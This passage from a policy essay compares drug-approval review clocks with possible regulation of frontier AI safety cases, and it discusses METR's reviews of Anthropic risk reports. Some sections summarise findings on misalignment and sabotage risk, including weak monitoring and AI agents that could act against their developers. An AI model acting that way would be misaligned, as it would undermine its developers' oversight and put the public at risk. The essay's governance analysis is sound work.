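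Both waits were short by the standards of drug regulation, but neither company had a published deadline. A drug company learns its goal date early and receives written questions, whereas Anthropic had to work out the government's objections from conversations. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in complaining, but without a timetable a regulator would also find it hard to show that it had treated two companies alike.

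### How long outside reviewers have had

The best-documented outside reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. The table shows the time between the date of each report and the date of METR's review.

| Subject of the review | Anthropic's report | METR's review | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
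| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 and weaker models automating research | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | At least 69 |
| Misalignment, as of July 2026 | August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | At least 50 |

These are elapsed times, so they don't show how long METR's staff worked on each review or waited for answers. METR may also have seen some drafts early.

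The sabotage review went through two rounds. METR (2026) reviewed the version of 11 February, received a revised version on 3 March and reviewed that too. This resembles the list of questions and company answers in a drug review, except that Opus 4.6 was already on sale.

METR also assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives a four-week assessment window, 16 February to 16 March, for all four companies.

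Testers sometimes get access before release. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Such tests can reveal a flaw quickly, but they don't replace a review of the company's whole argument. The EU code suggests that at least 20 business days is adequate for most model evaluations.

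### What METR found in October

METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

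METR also wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Faced with this result, a drug regulator would keep asking for evidence, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. A European committee in METR's position could have stopped the review clock and sent Anthropic a list of questions, but METR could only publish its opinion.

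METR's reason for reassurance may also not hold for later models. If a model is safe mostly because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor needs a new argument. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR similarly concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk.

### New models arrive faster than reviews

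Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, less than three months after Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). METR's opinion on the risk as of July came out seven weeks later. If EMA's 210-day review clock had started for Fable 5 on 1 June, it would have run until late December, even with no clock stops.

Google DeepMind has released models even faster. Gemini 4 Neon, which it released on 18 November 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis (November 2026), a company that tests AI models. At that rate, about one model every 12 days, Google DeepMind would release two more models during a review as short as METR's 29-day one.

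A regulator wouldn't necessarily need to review every model in full, since models in the same family can share much of their safety evidence. Companies can release small updates often partly because regulators take little time over each one. If every release meant a month's wait, companies would probably combine some updates into fewer releases, much as drug companies combine evidence for several uses in one application.

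### How close company reports come to safety cases

Buhl and colleagues suggest using safety cases both in companies' own decisions and in government regulation. For regulation, a government regulator would ask for any missing evidence and then decide whether the developer could go ahead.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the regulator also consider a "risk case", in which someone argues that the same system is dangerous, so that the regulator doesn't hear only from the developer. The regulator would then keep monitoring the system and quickly withdraw permission if new evidence undermined the original argument. This monitoring has no natural end date, so a single review clock couldn't cover it.

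Anthropic's risk reports already have some of the features of a safety case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. They published the report with reviews by METR and by other Anthropic staff. METR received an unredacted version of the later report on Opus 4.6, so it could check evidence that the public couldn't see.

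The reports differ from regulatory safety cases mainly in who decides what is safe enough. Anthropic can call a risk very low and continue, whereas a regulator would need its own standard for judging whether a "not fully negligible" risk was acceptable. Anthropic also wrote the pilot report as practice for future obligations under its own safety policy, which it can change.

The pilot appeared in October 2025 and covered models that Anthropic had deployed as of that summer. A regulator that received its first safety case after deployment would have to decide whether to recall a product. When the US government intervened over Fable 5 after launch, Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Raising the same concern before launch would have delayed the release without cutting off any users.

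## How would clock-stop rules work for frontier AI safety cases?

Drug-style review clocks could work for AI safety cases if the law made developers wait for a decision and gave them a reason to avoid pauses. Drug law meets both conditions by keeping an unapproved medicine off the market. Both are harder to meet for AI, because a developer can change its model during the review and use it internally while the clock is stopped.

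### Arguments for drug-style approval

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a similar proposal in *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on 20 expert interviews to compare foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other AI products depend) with the riskiest medical devices the FDA regulates. The report judged the models at least as complex as those devices and potentially as dangerous, and recommended that developers prove their models safe before selling them.

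The main argument for approval before release is that without it, the burden of proof falls on the public or the government, who have to find evidence of harm once people are using the product. The AI Now Institute points out that enforcement then often comes too late to repair the damage.

Other proposals borrow from aviation. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), a developer would need permission before a very large training run. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the safety requirements and on tests for each one. After training, the developer would run the tests and could release the model only if it met the requirements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release if a model fails its tests.

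### Arguments against it

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) rejects the comparison with drugs. Castro argues that drugs act physically on the body, while models are information products, closer to software or speech, and that the United States has long refused to make people seek approval before they publish. This argument is weaker for a model that can break into computer systems than for one that only writes essays, and Castro accepts that such break-ins are a legitimate concern.

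The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) doubts that the government could certify a model at all, because even developers, who have full access to their models, can't predict when one will confidently state a falsehood. A certificate might therefore give the public a false sense of security. But drug approval doesn't guarantee safety either, since some approved drugs later receive new warnings or are withdrawn, and a safety case claims only that a system is safe enough.

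Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, makes a more sympathetic critique with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that approval works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, see the company's tests, measure the risks and catch anyone who sells without permission. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Toxicologists know how to look for liver damage and estimate how often it occurs, whereas nobody has well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI.

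Carpenter and Ezell don't think these obstacles are permanent. Under the American drug law of 1906, the government could inspect and remove medicines only after they went on sale, and the present system took most of a century to develop. They also see the danger in learning from accidents, since a severe enough AI accident might be hard to recover from.

The AI Now Institute (2024) concludes that the FDA's methods apply most directly to specific uses of AI. A regulator can test an X-ray-reading tool on X-rays, but it has no full list of what a general-purpose model might do. This makes a review clock harder to design, because a deadline is useful only if reviewers can tell when a question has been answered.

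### Four rules adapted from drug regulation

OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal regulation in June 2026. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the government would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but couldn't block their release. Anthropic (2026) set out options that would let an agency block a release. Neither company proposed a rule for pausing a review while the developer answers questions.

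The four rules below are therefore an illustration adapted from drug regulation, and the numbers are invented. They assume that the law bars a release until the regulator decides, and that the regulator has 60 active days to do so.

| Rule | Who may use it | Limit in the illustration | Model in drug regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | The regulator | 7 days, before the clock starts | EMA's validation and the FDA's filing review |
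| Pause for answers | The regulator, when it sends its questions | Two pauses, of up to 45 and 10 days | EMA's clock stop |
| Extension for a changed model | The regulator, after the developer reports the change | One per cycle, of up to 20 active days | The FDA's extension for a major amendment |
| New cycle after a refusal | The developer, by resubmitting | 20 active days for small repairs, 60 for anything else | The FDA's resubmission goals |

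### The completeness check

The regulator would check that it had the written argument, the results of every test the argument relies on, and access to the exact model and safeguards the developer plans to release. This check would stop developers from filing unfinished safety cases to claim a place in the queue, as American drug companies did with unfinished applications before 1992.

Anthropic's plan includes a similar test. An agency could act against a developer if a required report was missing, or if the outside evaluator hadn't had enough time or access to do the work properly. Checking these points before the clock started would take less effort than punishing the developer later.

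An overworked regulator could abuse the check by sending back applications it had no time to read. It could also treat a scientific disagreement as a gap, as the FDA was accused of doing by Moderna over the company's flu vaccine. An application has a gap if the developer hasn't tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons, but reviewers should wait until the full review to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out that ability. A published checklist would make this distinction easier to enforce, and so would a right for developers to insist on a review, like the FDA's filing over protest.

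Developers could also game a checklist by running a superficial test for every item. The regulator would have to let such an application pass the check and criticise it afterwards, so the check can't replace a competent review.

### The capped pause

A pause would give the regulator time to resolve important questions before it had to approve or refuse a model. The regulator would send its questions at two fixed points and set a date for the answers. If the developer missed the date, the clock would restart and the regulator would decide on the evidence it had.

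AI developers should need less time than drug companies. A new drug trial can take years, but the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days, or about four weeks, as enough for most model evaluations. A 45-day pause would leave time to run an evaluation and write it up. A developer that needed several months would probably be retraining its model. In that case, the regulator should refuse the application and review the new model when it is ready.

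If the regulator could ask questions only at fixed points, as in Europe, it would be harder for it to stop the clock with a needless question. The developer could abuse the pause by filing before it had finished its hardest test, then completing the test before its answers were due. To prevent this, an AI regulator could copy EMA's rule against submitting unrequested data from new studies. The rule would need an exception for newly discovered dangers, which the developer should have to report at once.

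### The extension for a changed model

Without this rule, a developer could submit a cautious version of its model and release a different one. The developer would therefore have to report every change it made during the review, and the regulator would decide whether each change was material.

Anthropic's plan suggests a workable definition, although the company wrote it for a different purpose. A developer would have to publish a new safety document if a model was materially more capable in one of four risk areas than any it had already deployed, or if it deployed a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of similar ability. OpenAI also asks for clear thresholds for re-evaluating later versions. The Ada Lovelace Institute would have developers declare planned and foreseeable changes in advance, which would help the regulator schedule its work.

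A developer could split one large change into several small ones, each below the threshold. The regulator can prevent this by comparing every new version with the first one it received, rather than with the previous version. A regulator that is running late could also gain 20 days by classifying a trivial repair as material.

The rule could also deter developers from fixing safety flaws if every fix delayed the decision. The regulator could waive the extension for changes that it requested and that only tighten a safeguard. It would still need a quick test of the changed model, because a change meant to block one kind of misuse can affect how the model behaves in other situations.

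### The new cycle after a refusal

If the developer couldn't repair an application within the permitted pauses, the regulator would close it with a refusal that listed every deficiency it had found. The developer could resubmit after dealing with them.

The regulator could report two decisions as on time however long the gap between them, as with the FDA's review cycles. It should therefore also report the total time from the first submission.

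Developers could exploit a new cycle by resubmitting the same model under a new name, hoping to get more lenient reviewers. Anthropic raises a similar worry about "evaluator shopping" among private evaluators and suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. For a resubmission, the regulator could keep some of the original reviewers.

A developer might also abandon the refused model and apply with its successor. The regulator should then carry over any unresolved problem that the two models share. Anthropic's plan includes a tougher option that could let an agency bar a developer from deploying any more covered models until it corrected a violation. An FDA complete response letter, by contrast, concerns one application.

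### An illustrative 115-day review

Suppose the regulator uses all 60 active days, in rounds of 30, 20 and 10, and the developer uses both pauses in full. The review then takes 60 + 45 + 10 = 115 calendar days from the start of the clock, or 122 with the completeness check.

| Step | Active days used | Calendar day |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator sends its questions and the clock stops | 30 | 30 |
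| Developer answers and the clock restarts | 30 | 75 |
| Regulator sends its remaining questions and the clock stops | 50 | 95 |
| Developer answers and the clock restarts | 50 | 105 |
| Regulator decides | 60 | 115 |

The wait is almost twice the nominal deadline. The developer accounts for 48% of the wait, close to its share in the European example with both extensions.

A 115-day review is short for a medicine, but an AI developer can release newer models before it ends. If a review of Fable 5 had started on 1 June 2026, the decision would have come on 24 September, more than three weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. At its autumn pace, Google DeepMind would have released about nine models in 115 days.

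These comparisons assume that developers wouldn't adapt. They could combine updates into fewer releases or start the review process earlier. The scheme in *Certified Safe* settles the requirements and tests during training, so the developer would face fewer surprises once the clock started. Much of the review would then happen before day 0, and reporting the elapsed time without mentioning that earlier work would be misleading.

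### An update on day 50

Now suppose that the developer finishes an improved version on calendar day 50, when the clock has been stopped for 20 days. The new version is better at finding software flaws, so the change is material. The result depends on how the regulator and the developer handle it:

| Response to the update | Decision on the original | Decision on the update |
|---|---|---|
| The developer substitutes the update and the regulator adds 20 active days | None | Day 135 |
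| The developer substitutes the update and the regulator starts again | None | Day 165 |
| The developer holds the update back for a separate 20-day review | Day 115 | Day 135 |

The third row is usually best for the developer, who gets the update approved on the same day as in the first row and can sell the original for 20 days before that. The regulator also finishes reviewing the version it started with. If the regulator made substitution the faster choice, developers would keep sending new versions and the reviewers might never finish one.

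The answer changes if the update repairs a dangerous flaw. Holding it back would then mean releasing a version the developer knew to be worse. The developer should have to disclose the repair, and the regulator could make it a condition of approval even if the decision came later.

### A product that can change

A drug's active ingredient stays the same throughout the review, and results from one trial remain relevant to the next. By contrast, Carpenter and Ezell note that developers can change an AI model's behaviour with further training, and that the software around the model can also change the risk. A model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model connected to a company's computer network.

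The regulator could check that the model itself stays the same by recording its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The rest of the system would be harder to hold constant, because the developer may adjust its filters every week as users find ways around them, and a customer may connect the model to tools the regulator never saw.

Drug regulators also deal with change, however, because companies constantly revise how they make approved medicines. The FDA reviews these manufacturing changes under separate review-time goals. An AI regulator could have a similar fast track for small updates, but it would first have to learn which updates are small. Drug regulators had decades of chemistry and manufacturing data to help them judge this.

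### A paused model can still be useful

A drug company earns nothing from an unapproved medicine, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. It can also keep selling its older models. A 45-day pause may therefore cost the developer some sales but leave much of the new model's value intact.

Internal use also carries risks that an unapproved drug doesn't. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little danger that somebody will seize it for another use, whereas thieves can copy a model. A model with access to its developer's internal systems could also do damage there. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main challenges for any approval scheme.

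One remedy is to also apply the review to internal use. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) considers a proposal to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation, finds this more practical in principle than a ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough.

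During a pause, the regulator could let the developer test the model and use it to answer the regulator's questions, but not to build a successor. That would give the developer a reason to answer quickly. But the rule would be hard to enforce, because the same employees and computers may do both kinds of work, and an outside inspector might struggle to tell which kind they were doing.

If the model is already on the market, pausing the clock rewards the developer for answering slowly, so the regulator should keep the clock running or restrict the model until the answers arrive. Under Anthropic's plan, an agency could impose a provisional restriction in an emergency, but it would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. That limit could guard against misuse of the power to restrict models.

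### What happens when time runs out

Suppose the regulator reaches its 60th active day without a decision. The law could treat its silence as approval or as refusal, or could leave the model waiting:

| Rule at the deadline | Immediate result | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | The developer can release the model | The developer floods the regulator with material, or the regulator asks needless questions to stop the clock |
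| Automatic refusal | The model stays unreleased and the developer can appeal | The regulator lets difficult applications expire without giving reasons |
| No effect | The model stays unreleased until the regulator decides | The regulator takes as long as it likes |

OpenAI proposes something close to the first rule. If the government missed its deadline because it lacked staff, equipment or capacity, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects developers from delays at an agency that Congress has failed to fund. Under OpenAI's plan, the government couldn't block a model even after a damning evaluation, so the deadline would only end the developer's duty to wait.

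In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) objects that "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". A busy regulator would be the most likely to miss a dangerous model. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead.

Automatic approval also makes it much more important whether the clock stops while the developer answers questions. In the 115-day example, the developer spends 55 days answering them. If those days counted towards the 60-day limit, the regulator would have five days for its own work before the developer could release the model, and slow developers would gain the most. With a clock stop, the regulator keeps its 60 days however long the answers take.

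Automatic refusal gives the public more protection, but it would punish the developer for the regulator's shortcomings. If a missed deadline has no effect, the result in practice is the same as a refusal, except that the developer has no decision to challenge. Applications can then wait a long time, as they did at the FDA before 1992.

A reasonable compromise would start with one short extension, with the reason made public. If the regulator still hasn't decided when the extension ends, the default could depend on whether the release is reversible. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, so a limited release under close monitoring might be tolerable. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the files that anyone could use to run it, a missed deadline should count as a refusal, because no regulator can recall every copy.

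### Delay to useful and defensive systems

Castro argues that federal reviews are too slow for products developed in months, and notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A 60-day limit would avoid delays that long, but even short waits have drawbacks. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the voluntary 30-day window could delay businesses' access to new capabilities.

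Delays could do the most harm to defensive uses. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems, but if the hospital has to wait 115 days, attackers may find the flaws first with another model. An exception like the one drug law makes for some seriously ill patients could partly solve this problem. The June 2026 White House order similarly gives trusted partners early access.

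An AI regulator could allow this kind of access while the clock was stopped. But each new partner is another place where the model could leak, and a developer with enough paying partners would have little reason to hurry. The regulator would have to limit the number of partners and perhaps stop the developer from charging them more than its costs.

### Foreign competition

Castro also warns that foreign developers would face fewer constraints, and that Americans could still download their published models. This is a serious problem for any national approval scheme, because domestic rules can delay a domestic model without reducing the danger from a comparable foreign one.

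The objection is weaker for models that developers sell as an online service. A country with a large market can also make foreign companies wait for approval, as drug regulators do. Carpenter and Ezell accept that developers might move to places with lighter rules, and think common international standards would matter far more for AI than for medicines. But they point out that Europe's drug rules were once looser than America's and became stricter, so competition between countries doesn't inevitably weaken regulation.

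If a foreign rival is two months behind, a 115-day review could let it catch up, while a 30-day review would not. That would justify keeping the pauses short, but not skipping the questions.

### Scarce reviewers

Khan estimates that a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Hiring would be a bigger problem than computing power, since the centre would compete with AI companies for the few people who can do the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses British regulators for comparison, and its 2023 figures give the Civil Aviation Authority more than 1,000 staff and the nuclear regulator around 700.

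The regulator's workload depends on how many models need a full review. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each filed one application every 90 days, the regulator would receive about 20 a year and would be actively working on three or four at a time. If all five filed every 12 days, it would receive about 150 a year and have 25 in progress at once. A threshold that exempts small updates would therefore help the regulator manage its workload more than a modest budget increase would.

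Clock stops ease reviewers' workload only if they can switch to another application during the pause. If a regulator had only a few specialists in biological weapons, for example, two sets of answers arriving in the same week could still cause a backlog. The clock would restart for both even if nobody was free to read one of them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends mandatory industry fees, which would raise the same worry about dependence as the FDA's fees do. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and technical staff, act as assessors. Khan thinks that because there are so few developers, government assessors might be faster to organise than a new industry of private ones.

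*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes another approach, with independent examiners working inside AI companies. They could ask questions while the developer was still building the model, leaving fewer for the formal review. But examiners who work alongside a company's staff for years may come to share its view of what is safe. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, industry and the administration could instead agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

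### Political pressure and small companies

The Cato Institute warns that officials could use an approval system to punish companies they dislike, and cites the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. An official could punish a company quietly with a clock stop, because a long list of technical questions looks more respectable than a ban.

Anthropic suggests protections under which the agency could act only on listed violations, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and might need a court's permission before imposing a penalty. Rules for the clock would add another protection, because a court or a journalist could question the agency if one company's reviews were always paused for twice as long as its rivals'.

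AEI also objects that compliance costs favour large, established companies. Anthropic's plan would cover only developers that have trained a very large model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. That protects most start-ups, but Khan, discussing OpenAI's plan, warns that a growing company could face the full cost just as it tried to join the frontier. Help before submission might solve this, though shorter forms wouldn't.

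### What an AI regulator would need to publish

Neither active time nor elapsed time is enough to judge an AI regulator, and an average of either can hide a few very long reviews. The regulator should publish a record for each application, including those it refused or the developer withdrew:

| Figure | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Dates of submission, clock start, each stop and restart, and final decision | Active, applicant and elapsed time |
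| The main reason for each pause, and whether the developer disputed it | Whether questions concerned missing tests, unclear answers or new risks |
| Extra time requested and granted | Whether the caps have any force |
| Material changes during the review, with dates | Whether updates caused the delay |
| Where the model was in use during each pause, including inside the company | How much the pause cost the developer and who remained exposed |
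| Outcome, and the link to any earlier application | Whether new cycles hide a long wait |
| Days overdue, and any release by default | Whether the regulator has enough staff |

Each year the regulator should also publish the median and longest elapsed times, the number of applications it sent back as incomplete, and the age of every open application. If it left out open applications, it could improve its figures by finishing the easy reviews and leaving the hard ones.

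In the 115-day example, the public record would list 60 active days, 55 applicant days, two pauses and an on-time decision. It would also state whether the developer had used the model to build its successor during those 55 days, a disclosure that drug regulators have never needed to make.

Developers would object that the dates reveal their plans, and with about five companies, removing the names wouldn't hide much. The regulator could publish the full record only after it had decided. For refused and withdrawn models, it could set a fixed delay, perhaps six months, and leave out technical details that would help an attacker. The dates should rarely need to stay secret for longer, since by then the developer would probably have moved on to another model.
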